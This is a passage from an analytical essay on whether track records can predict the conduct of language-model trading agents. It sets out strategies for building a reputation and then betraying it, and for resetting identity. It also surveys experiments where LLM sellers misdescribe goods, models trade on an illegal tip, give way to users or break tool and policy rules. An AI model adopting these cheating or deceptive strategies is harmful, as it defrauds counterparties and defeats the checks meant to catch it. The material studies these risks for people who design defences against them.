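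The buyer could instead count each failure several times. If a failure counts as five, the score after 40 good deals and one betrayal is 41/47, or 0.872, and the buyer immediately stops placing large orders. The agent would then need 50 good deliveries, instead of ten, to offset each further betrayal. However, an honest agent that delivers 96 per cent of its orders would eventually have a score of only 0.83, and would lose the large orders too.

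In this example, no single penalty can both stop the large orders after the cheat's one betrayal in 41 deals and keep an honest agent with a 4 per cent failure rate above the threshold in the long run. The first requires a failure to count for more than 3.1 successes, and the second requires it to count for no more than 2.4. The formula counts one failure in 41 deals for the cheat and about one in 25 for the honest agent, so the cheat has the better record on frequency alone.

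### Changing the agent, restarting and trading at machine speed

Human sellers can use all these strategies, but some are easier for a company that sells through a language-model agent. A human shopkeeper with a good record would have to change character or sell the shop to make a similar switch. The company can build a record with a careful model and an honest prompt, then replace either just before a large order arrives. It can also keep both and change a tool, for instance by removing the agent's access to the system that ships goods. The agent's name and score stay the same in each case.

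Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, expect agents in open networks to forge identities, replace their code and move between fields of business to escape a bad record. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and the identity that carries its reputation, with a separate reputation for each field. The link would expose a change of code, and separate reputations would prevent an agent from earning trust in an easy field and using it in another. Their evidence is a prototype, used to measure the overhead of verification, and simulations of the reputation scheme. Neither proposal would stop a seller that stays in one field, keeps the same code and waits for a larger order before cheating.

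An agent that has exploited its reputation can also escape the consequences by restarting under a new name. The standard result on cheap pseudonyms is from a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, when newcomers can enter freely, no equilibrium does better than one in which they have to "pay their dues". For example, a newcomer might have to accept small orders or poor terms for a while. These dues make a good name harder to replace, but they also burden honest newcomers because of the dishonest ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation formally requires identity to be costly. That fits the result if the dues count as part of the cost, since a new account can be free to open and still take a long time to make useful.

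Language-model agents can build a reputation quickly and at little expense. In the value-imbalance example, the seller earns its reputation through 40 deals of 5 dollars and may even make a small profit on them. Having to complete these deals would deter a 2,000-dollar theft only if doing so cost more than 2,000 dollars. The time required used to add to the deterrent. A person who trades once a week needs most of a year to complete 40 deals, but an agent that closes one a minute needs 40 minutes, and its operator can run many such agents at once. Hu and colleagues warn of "reputation laundering" and false assurance at machine speed.

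Kreps and Wilson's analysis suggests that faster trading also changes when the cheating happens. In their model, behaviour depends on the number of encounters left rather than the time left. When they fit more and more encounters, each for a smaller stake, into the same period, the rivals stay away until "the very last instant". In the example with the selfish supplier, the risky phase began with 49 orders to go. At one order a week, that phase lasts nearly a year, and a manager might notice the change. At one a minute, it lasts 49 minutes and could be over before the manager next checks.

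A buyer that relies on its own dealings with a seller has some protection that a public rating system lacks. An operator can produce public ratings by having its agents trade with each other, but it can't add to the buyer's private record unless the buyer takes part. The buyer can therefore limit how quickly the record grows, but it can't choose which configuration the seller runs during those dealings.

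### Whose strategy is it?

The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, may plan the betrayal without the model deceiving anyone on its own initiative. The model could follow an honest prompt for 50 orders and a dishonest one for the next, or keep sending truthful messages while the operator secretly stops shipping. The buyer then needs to know the operator's incentives and any changes to the agent's configuration. A contract or a deposit can deter the operator even if the risk of losing its reputation has no effect on the model's behaviour.

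Alternatively, the operator may want honest trade while the model itself cheats when the opportunity is good enough. A strategy like the one Kreps and Wilson describe depends on how many dealings remain and what the model's record is worth. The model itself retains nothing between exchanges, so it has to get this information from its prompt or stored notes. Checking the configuration for changes would not reveal the problem, because the configuration stays the same when the model starts to cheat.

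A model could also produce the same sequence of events without a plan. If the text of a large order makes it more likely to cheat, it could deliver 50 small orders and default on the large one, even though it didn't deliver the small ones to gain trust. The buyer loses the same amount either way, and the model's record before the large order looks identical.

### Experiments with language-model sellers

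Lei and colleagues built a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, to see whether language-model sellers exploit a rating system without being explicitly told to. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds in each of five runs. A high-quality item cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8, while a low-quality item cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller therefore made a profit of 6 dollars by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality, compared with 4 for selling a real high-quality item. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, then rated the seller with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The sellers' prompt set maximising total profit as their sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked.

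In every round the experimenters also interviewed each seller, offering two answers to each question. All sellers said they would switch to low quality in a final round after which their reputation would be deleted. In 63 per cent of the interviews about restarting, sellers chose to reset their identity, but the experimenters had told them that they already had many bad reviews because of past fraud. The figure for value imbalance was 23 per cent, but there the experimenters asked whether sellers would cut prices to gain a reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". Sellers in this market could not set prices, and no item cost more than 8 dollars, so the experiment did not test whether a seller would cheat when a much larger sum became available.

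The sellers behaved less deceptively than their interview answers suggested. They sold an average of 45.8 misdescribed items per run, about 13 per cent of all sales. (A separate table gives 131.6 misdescribed items listed per run, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure because every listed item sold.) They also restarted with a fresh reputation an average of 10.6 times per run. Lei and colleagues report that the number of low-quality items, honestly described or not, settled at 10 to 13 per round from the second round onwards, or roughly one per seller. If every seller had acted on its interview answer, the final round would have had far more, because each seller had the budget to make nine. The clearest sign of a late change is in the sellers' written reasoning, where themes of deception became more common in rounds 8 to 10.

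The market gave sellers no financial reason to build a reputation, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings. A seller that only maximised profit would have cheated on every item from the first round, earning 54 dollars per round instead of 16. The experiment shows that these sellers sometimes cheat when told to maximise profit, but it is weak evidence that they build a reputation in order to exploit it.

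In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit (8 dollars for a high-quality item). The buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar, and a seller caught cheating lost 2 dollars overall. Misdescribed sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. The deposit does not depend on future trade, so it works as well in the last round as in the first. With these payoffs, cheating on a guaranteed item stops being worthwhile once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. But when the experimenters told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, the deposit made little difference, with 8.0 misdescribed sales per run compared with 9.8 without it.

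*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests private records more directly. In each market, four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, interacted for 16 rounds, and each condition had 15 markets. Each customer had a large or a small problem, which only the expert could diagnose. The expert could sell a cheap treatment that didn't solve a large problem, sell an expensive one that the customer didn't need, or charge the expensive price for a cheap one. In half the conditions, customers could recognise the experts they had dealt with before, but they never saw how an expert had treated anyone else.

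Being recognisable had only small and inconsistent effects on the experts' honesty. Experts with no special instructions, and those told to look after their own interests, tried to defraud customers throughout, a pattern Erlei and Meub describe as stable across the rounds. Instructing experts to care about customers' welfare or about fair outcomes had a much larger effect, although experts concerned with fairness more often sold treatment that customers didn't need. The uninstructed experts never behaved honestly for long enough to build a reputation they could exploit. Customers could have learned something useful about these experts by keeping track of unsolved problems, but they mostly chose by price.

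Both experiments are simulations, so they can't show how often deployed agents build up trust in order to abuse it.

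## Experiments that repeat or reword the same task

The simplest test of whether an agent has a disposition is to give it the same task again. A harder test keeps the task but changes its wording. Both results depend on whether researchers compare the agent's actions, its success rate or its answer to a single question.

### Running the same task again

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. In one task, the agent had to look up a colleague's address and email her about a change of time. The tools were simulations that always gave the same reply to the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

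One of Yagubyan's measures, tool-sequence consistency, compares the lists of tools that two runs used. It counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If the supplier's agent checked the stock, accepted the order and booked a courier on one run, but skipped the stock check on the next, the score would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency compares the details that the agent passed to each tool, such as a date or a recipient. Tool sequences averaged 0.87 and arguments 0.69, so the agents usually took the same steps but often filled in the details differently. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because arguments score zero wherever two runs use different tools at the same step.

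When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time. Yagubyan suggests that checking those two steps would catch most of the variation. But the tasks were short (easy ones averaged 1.9 tool calls and hard ones 3.0), so runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

Four of the requests were deliberately vague, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Argument consistency was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others, while sequence consistency was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the others. Vagueness affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. Four tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that a buyer will get more repeatable behaviour by stating the product, quantity and date than by asking for "the usual".

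Agents that varied their steps also failed more often. When sequence consistency was above the median, 90 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61 per cent when it was below. Argument consistency did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That may be true of the wording of an email, but in a purchase order such variation could change the quantity, the price or the account to pay.

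*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 tasks in a simulated patient-record system, where an agent can order tests and medication. Each model attempted each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others. On 28 tasks the clinical content differed, for example in the dose or the substance to be tested.

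In 22 of the 43 cases, the benchmark recorded a failure on all five runs. A record of outcomes can therefore look steady even though the agent acts differently each time. Here, all the hidden variation was in failed runs, and a buyer would have avoided this agent anyway because it passed only 18 per cent of its runs. Hidden variation in successful runs would be more dangerous, because one of the varying actions might be harmless on a small order and costly on a large one. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply to other models, and both models they tested were much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

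### Consistently right and consistently wrong

An agent that does the same thing every time may be repeating a mistake. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The agents could search for a document, read it and give an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent, averaging 4.2.

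Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent on questions where a model used no more than two sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent where it used four or more. Difficulty explains part of this gap, since easy questions tend to produce both short paths and right answers. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between fewer sequences and higher accuracy remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude.

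Depending on the model, agents used at most two sequences but still usually gave the wrong answer on 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions. Such cases made up 61 per cent of Claude's errors and 25 per cent of Llama's. Some of these errors were scoring mistakes. On the hardest questions, about 30 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct but written slightly differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real errors, which the model kept repeating.

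This limits what repetition can achieve. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87 or 88 per cent for three of the models, but left 38 to 46 per cent of questions unanswered. In a smaller test with 20 questions, removing randomness by lowering Claude's temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the average number of different action sequences per question from 1.7 to one, but accuracy stayed at 85 per cent.

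Mehta repeated the comparison on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real faults in open-source software. The new comparison used the variation in the number of steps between runs, as a percentage of the average. The models ranked in the same order as before: Claude, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama. Mehta takes this as a sign that consistency is a stable property of a model. But with four models, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The amount of variation also rose a great deal, from 8.2 to 17.7 per cent for Claude and from 22.1 to 68.9 per cent for Llama. The ranking could somewhat help a buyer choose between two suppliers, but a buyer deciding whether one agent is above a break-even rate needs the actual figure.

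Some researchers deliberately measure consistency separately from success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and used this formula, where *p* is the agent's success rate on one task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues tested the consistency of 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency, as does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The models were only modestly consistent, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones,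 possibly because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways.

### What test-retest reliability means for a track record

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrowed a standard measure of test-retest reliability, the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models on GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find facts in several documents and combine them. For the least reliable model on GAIA, about 70 per cent of the variation in results therefore came from differences between runs of the same task.

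A high ICC helps anyone who wants to repeat a test, but it doesn't always make a track record more useful. Suppose one supplier's agent has a 96 per cent chance of delivering each order, whatever the product. All its variation is between runs, so its ICC is zero, yet the Beta formula forecasts its deliveries very well. Another supplier's agent always delivers 24 of its 25 products and never delivers the other, so its ICC is 1. A buyer who orders each of those 25 products twice will see 48 successes and 2 failures, the same record as the purchasing agent's.

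If the buyer has kept a record for each product, it can predict with certainty the result of ordering any of those 25 again. If the supplier adds a twenty-sixth product, the buyer can only guess which group it belongs to, using the overall rate of 96 per cent. The more an agent's results depend on the task, the more a forecast depends on whether the trustor has seen the next task before.

### Changing the format and the wording

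Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in a prompt's layout could greatly alter a model's measured ability. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they changed only things like capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between a label and its text, and compared ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Using larger models or adding examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so developers had no generally good format to adopt.

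Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it the highest probability among the permitted options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this method and rigid answer matching both penalise models for giving a right answer in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. (They also report a range of 0.17 under the new scoring, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

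Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if a new wording corrects as many answers as it spoils. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27 per cent, at least one template changed the result, and on the hardest science questions the figure was 48 per cent. A stable average is therefore more reassuring to someone comparing models on a thousand questions than to a buyer with a single large order to place.

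The paraphrase test by Rabanser and colleagues has the same limitation, because it divides an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. It still showed substantial differences between models, with modest improvements in the latest ones. Surprisingly, rewording instructions reduced accuracy more than making tools fail or changing the format of their data. Rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain all of this, since τ-bench mainly judges an agent by the final state of the customer's bookings.

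Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs. They approximate the model as a smooth function near one prompt and derive an upper limit on how much the probability of the next token can change:

|log p(token given prompt A) − log p(token given prompt B)| ≤ gradient × distance

Here the gradient is how steeply the log probability changes with the input, and the distance is how far apart the two prompts are in the model's numerical representation. The limit would be close to zero if models represented prompts with the same meaning almost identically, but Liu and Chu found that it is much higher and hard to reduce. A high limit allows large differences but doesn't prove that they occur. However, the limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

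### Rewording a decision about conduct

Most of these tests have a right answer, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent also wants to know whether it will behave honestly. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn designed a simulation in which a model trades shares on behalf of a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Experimenters later repeated it with seven models. They made 36 superficial changes to the text, such as new names, different punctuation and paraphrased sentences, and ran each version 300 times.

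Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in every version. The other four models varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43 per cent of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88 per cent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management, a difference far too large to be chance. A trustor that counted honest runs would have given the same model a Beta score of about 0.57 under the first name and 0.12 under the second. For the three models that always refused, a record from the original wording would have correctly predicted their conduct under all 36 other wordings. However, this was only one scenario, and insider trading is an easy offence for a model to recognise.

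Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses questions about whether to deal first with a living creature or an object. Rewording 262 of them produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the creature first. The experimenters had removed any paraphrase that either of two judging models rated unfaithful, so the test covered only careful rewording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) covers four open models under pressure from a user to change their answers. Whether a model gave in was only moderately consistent across different phrasings of the same challenge, although the broad ranking of the models was stable.

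### A gamble in 68 versions

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested the stability of a single preference in much more detail. They offered a model a choice between a gamble, with a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens (game points) and otherwise nothing, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked about each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, then estimated the amount at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure payment, which economists call the certainty equivalent. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that cares only about the average will refuse 9 and can accept 10, and its estimate will be about 9.5. A lower estimate indicates a dislike of risk.

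They then changed the prompt in ways that should not affect a genuine preference. In 37 structural versions they presented the same information differently, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". In 31 semantic versions they added a sentence that might sway the model, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review its answer. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the reply, and whether the model saw all eleven amounts together or one at a time.

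The table gives the results for four leading models. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stayed the same, and each of the other rows is the largest difference between versions. All figures are in tokens, and a higher number means a less stable model.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
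| Structure of the text | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the reply | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Three of the models barely shifted, while Claude Opus 5 shifted by up to 1.5 tokens on a gamble worth 10. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but their own numbers show the opposite. They call the standard deviation "sampling stability", so readers can easily mistake a high score, which means low stability, for high stability.

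The rows for structure and added sentences leave out the fifth of versions that deviated most (about seven of the 37 and six of the 31), so a score of zero means that a model gave the same answer to most of the rewordings, but not necessarily all. The omitted versions could be the ones that matter to a trustor, because a rare wording that changes an agent's behaviour may first appear on an expensive order.

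### Are newer models more stable?

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, varying the reply format, the order of the options, how the amounts were presented and whether the model explained its reasoning. Newer generations were generally more stable, and so were larger models within each generation. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models also rose, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, making GPT-5.6 almost exactly risk-neutral.

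They suggest that the two changes have the same cause. A newer model may multiply 20 by one half, get 10, and compare the result with the sure amount, which gives the same answer whatever the question's wording. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could see all the amounts at once or write out their reasoning, which supports this explanation because both make the calculation easier. The stability would then be evidence that the model can do the calculation, but little evidence about its character.

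Mikaelson and colleagues also tested models on realistic scenarios without an obvious calculation. When a poor outcome meant less of something, such as revenue, rewording shifted the models' choices by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. When a poor outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06, even though the models were avoiding risk and not maximising the average. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation lets it settle on one rule, whatever that rule is. By this reasoning, a supplier's agent might handle "ship every paid order" the same way under any wording, but the wording might easily change its decision about which of two customers gets the last of the stock.

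The evidence for the trend comes from testing one company's models on one gamble. Claude Opus 5 is also a recent model, but it was the least stable of the four in the table. A model that is stable under rewording can also behave differently when the task itself changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, became more cautious as the payoffs grew.

Rabanser and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion about agents that carry out whole tasks. Over 24 months of new models, they found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The two findings are compatible, because a model can become very steady in single decisions, such as the gamble, and still behave differently between runs of a long task that requires many decisions. An agent that takes its usual next step 98 per cent of the time will follow its usual path through 30 steps only about 55 per cent of the time.

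### What a buyer can't repeat or reword

The purchasing agent cannot run most of these experiments on its supplier. Mehta's runs were independent because each started fresh and the tools kept no trace of earlier runs. Each real order changes the stock and the agent's memory, so the model may receive a different prompt even if the buyer sends the same text.

The buyer also writes only part of that prompt and rarely sees the rest. Liu and Chu found that the template around a question usually influences a model's scores for the next token more than the question does. If the same is true of trading agents, the part the buyer rarely sees may matter more than the order.

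Suppose the supplier has ten versions of its standing instructions, all with the same meaning. Under five of them the agent delivers 99 per cent of orders of any size, and under the other five it delivers 85 per cent. A buyer that has dealt with only one of the better versions will see a success rate of about 99 per cent, which gives the 200,000-dollar order an expected gain of 17,800 dollars. If the supplier picks a version at random just before that order, the correct forecast is 92 per cent and the expected gain falls to 2,400 dollars. The chosen version has an even chance of being one with the 85 per cent rate, at which the buyer should expect to lose money on the order. The buyer could not discover this risk by placing more orders under the old version.

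If the supplier had picked a version at random for every order, the buyer's success rate would have been around 92 per cent, and the forecast would have been right. A record that covers many wordings can therefore be better evidence than a longer record with fewer failures under a single wording. The buyer can add some of this variety by rewording its own small orders and checking whether the outcomes change, but it has to rely on the supplier to test the rest of the prompt.

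## Experiments that compare behaviour across different situations

To measure whether an agent behaves consistently across situations, researchers have to change the situation itself, because repeating or rewording a small order can't show how the agent will treat a large one. Psychologists spent decades arguing about how consistent people are across situations, and researchers now apply many of their methods to language models.

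### The argument about human traits

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat in another. Walter Mischel drew on results like these in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, where he argued that measures of a personality trait rarely had a correlation above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A measure with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

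Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act was the wrong thing to predict. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day predicted another poorly, but the average of many days predicted the average of other days well. Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that Epstein had mostly averaged the same behaviour over time. In their own study of students' conscientiousness, averaging made behaviour within each situation look much more stable but barely raised the correlation between situations.

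In 2001 William Fleeson suggested a way to reconcile these findings. He asked people several times a day how they were behaving, and found that a typical person was withdrawn at some moments and talkative at others, but that each person's average was very stable. He therefore described a trait as a whole distribution of behaviour, with a steady centre and a wide spread. Knowing the centre helps a buyer that will place hundreds of varied orders, but it helps much less with one unusual order.

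### Separating the agent from the situation

Researchers often split behaviour into parts:

behaviour = overall average + agent effect + situation effect + agent-by-situation interaction + noise

The agent effect is how much one agent differs from the others across all situations. The situation effect is how much a situation changes every agent's behaviour. The interaction is the further change a situation produces in one particular agent, and the noise is the variation between identical runs.

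Suppose one supplier's agent, A, delivers 97 per cent of small orders, and another's, B, delivers 93 per cent. The table shows two ways they might handle large orders.

| | Small orders | Large orders, situation effect only | Large orders, with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Agent B | 93% | 83% | 92% |

With only a situation effect, both agents lose ten points. A is still better, so a buyer that ranked them by their small orders would rank them correctly. But a buyer that used A's 97 per cent as a forecast would expect to gain 13,400 dollars on the 200,000-dollar order, when the true expectation is a loss of 8,600 dollars.

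With the interaction, the agents lose nine points on average, but A loses 17 and B loses only one. B is now the better choice and the only agent above the break-even rate of 91 per cent. A buyer who relied on the small orders would have overestimated A's success rate and wrongly ranked A above B.

Many studies report only correlations between situations, which show whether agents keep their relative positions. If every agent scored ten points lower on large orders than on small ones, the correlation between the two sets of scores could still be 1.

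### What averaging can do

Epstein's argument has an exact form, which Charles Spearman and William Brown had published in 1910. If *r* is the correlation between single acts, the correlation between the average of *k* acts and the average of *k* others is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at 0.2, averages of 20 acts correlate at 4/4.8, or 0.83. So a trait can be strong and useful even when single acts are only weakly correlated.

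The purchasing agent, however, has to predict one order, not the average of the next 20. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an average of *k* acts and one further act is the square root of *r* × *R*. This is 0.41 for 20 acts and 0.43 for 50. However long the record, the correlation can't exceed the square root of 0.2, or 0.45.

The formula also holds only if past and future acts come from the same mix of situations. Suppose behaviour on two small orders, or on two large ones, has a correlation of 0.5, while behaviour on a small order and a large one has a correlation of 0.1. The averages of 20 small orders and 20 large ones then have a correlation of 20 × 0.1 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 0.19. Averaging more orders can't raise this above 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Mischel and Peake's students showed the same pattern.

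### Prompted police officers and kind assistants

Employers sometimes select staff with situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic problem at work and ask what the candidate would do. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave tests of this kind to language models, mainly Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, and analysed four million answers. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios, and a language model expanded them to 4,000. Each scenario offered six reasonable actions, each representing one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. The model answered as many invented police officers, each with a biography and one of eight styles, such as "Problem Solver" or "Avoider".

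The scenario accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variance in the answers, and the average effect of the persona for 3.8 per cent. Yost and colleagues argue that the remaining 57.3 per cent is not random noise because ties were rare, though this evidence is indirect. If they are right, much of the remainder is probably interaction, meaning that the persona's effect depends on the scenario.

The personas' trait scores, each of which combines many answers, hardly changed when the experimenters repeated the test. The aggregation formula shows how the scores can be this steady even though the persona explains only 3.8 per cent of the variance in answers. Removing the scenario effect leaves 61.1 per cent of the variance, and the persona accounts for about 6 per cent of that, so two single answers would have a correlation of about 0.06. If everything else averages out, scores based on 200 scenarios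 would still have a correlation of 0.93. A very stable score can therefore be a poor predictor of the next decision.

These personas ran mostly on one small model, and agents that run on different models could vary more. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) varied both the model and the persona. It gave five models five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 combinations judge each other's replies against written principles of kindness. The judges were not told which combination had written a reply, and the combinations wrote their replies without being shown the principles. *EigenBench* then merged the judgements into one score for each combination, giving more weight to judges that had high scores themselves.

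The choice of model accounted for 21 per cent of the variance in these scores. Chang and colleagues attribute the other 79 per cent to the persona, but that figure is all the variance that remains within a model, so it also includes the interaction between model and persona, and any noise. Even so, the result suggests that a supplier could change its agent's manner considerably by rewriting only the prompt.

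Each score is an average over many questions, so the variance figures don't measure how behaviour changes with the situation. A separate test compared five models, without personas, on three sets of questions: open-ended questions from Reddit, requests that volunteers wrote for AI assistants, and moral dilemmas. Chang and colleagues describe the results as relatively consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the kindest on every set, but GPT-4.1 was third on the Reddit questions and last on the other two sets. Grok 4 was fourth on the Reddit questions and second on the volunteers' requests.

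The published scores have correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 between pairs of question sets. These figures are rough because they come from only five models. But each score averages many judgements, so the shortfall from 1 probably reflects both noise and real differences in how the models compare from one question set to another.

The models in both studies only wrote or chose an answer. They had no tools, and their answers had no consequences.

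### Predicting a model from its own record

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closest to testing what a trust model does. They measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under some conditions, then tested whether this record predicted its behaviour under others. They used nine models and ran three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without extended reasoning, which made 12 versions in all.

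One of the nine evaluations measures how easily a model gives way to a user. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists on a different answer, and the experimenters count how often the model abandons the right one. Each of 57 academic subjects is a separate condition. The task was to use a model's record on 34 subjects to predict its rates on the other 23.

Other evaluations test agents that can use tools. In one, the model works for an airline and can change bookings, while a simulated customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. In another, a forbidden tool would do the job as well as the permitted one, and the model faces growing pressure to use the forbidden one.

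For each model, Blandfort and Pawar scored each prediction by its correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A prediction scores well if it identifies the conditions in which the model behaves worse than usual. The model's overall rate does not affect the score, so in terms of the formula above, they set aside the agent effect and studied the situation effect and the interaction.

They also estimated how much of the variation between conditions is specific to one model:

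model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is 0 when r_pool equals *c*, which means all the reliable variation is a situation effect, and 1 when r_pool is 0, which means all of it is interaction.

The share was about 0.04 for answering knowledge questions, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.10 for deliberately choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, 0.62 for using forbidden tools, 0.76 for demographic bias in decisions such as loans, and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The last figure comes from only seven conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar use these estimates to rank the evaluations, not as exact quantities. The ranking suggests that models tend to fail the same knowledge questions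 but break rules in different situations. This interaction between model and situation makes it hard to infer one agent's conduct from another's.

A model's predictions of its own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did when it had only a description of the situation, and 0.19 when it was given its measured record. In a comparison that Blandfort and Pawar had specified before the final test, the record improved predictions by 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.23. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record. The record therefore contains useful information, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

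Some of the analyst's success came from general knowledge. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 first made predictions from a model's name and a description of the situation. Adding the model's record improved them by only 0.08, whereas other models gained 0.24 from reading each other's records. Models predicted no better from their own records than from those of other models, so they don't appear to have any private insight beyond what the records show.

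A much simpler method reached 0.53 by averaging what other models did in the same condition, without using any information about the model in question. The table compares this method with the analyst's predictions for the eight evaluations that provided a record.

| Behaviour | Analyst with the model's own record | Average of other models in the same condition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.48 | 0.89 |
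| Answering knowledge questions | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Giving way to a mistaken user | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −0.12 | −0.09 |

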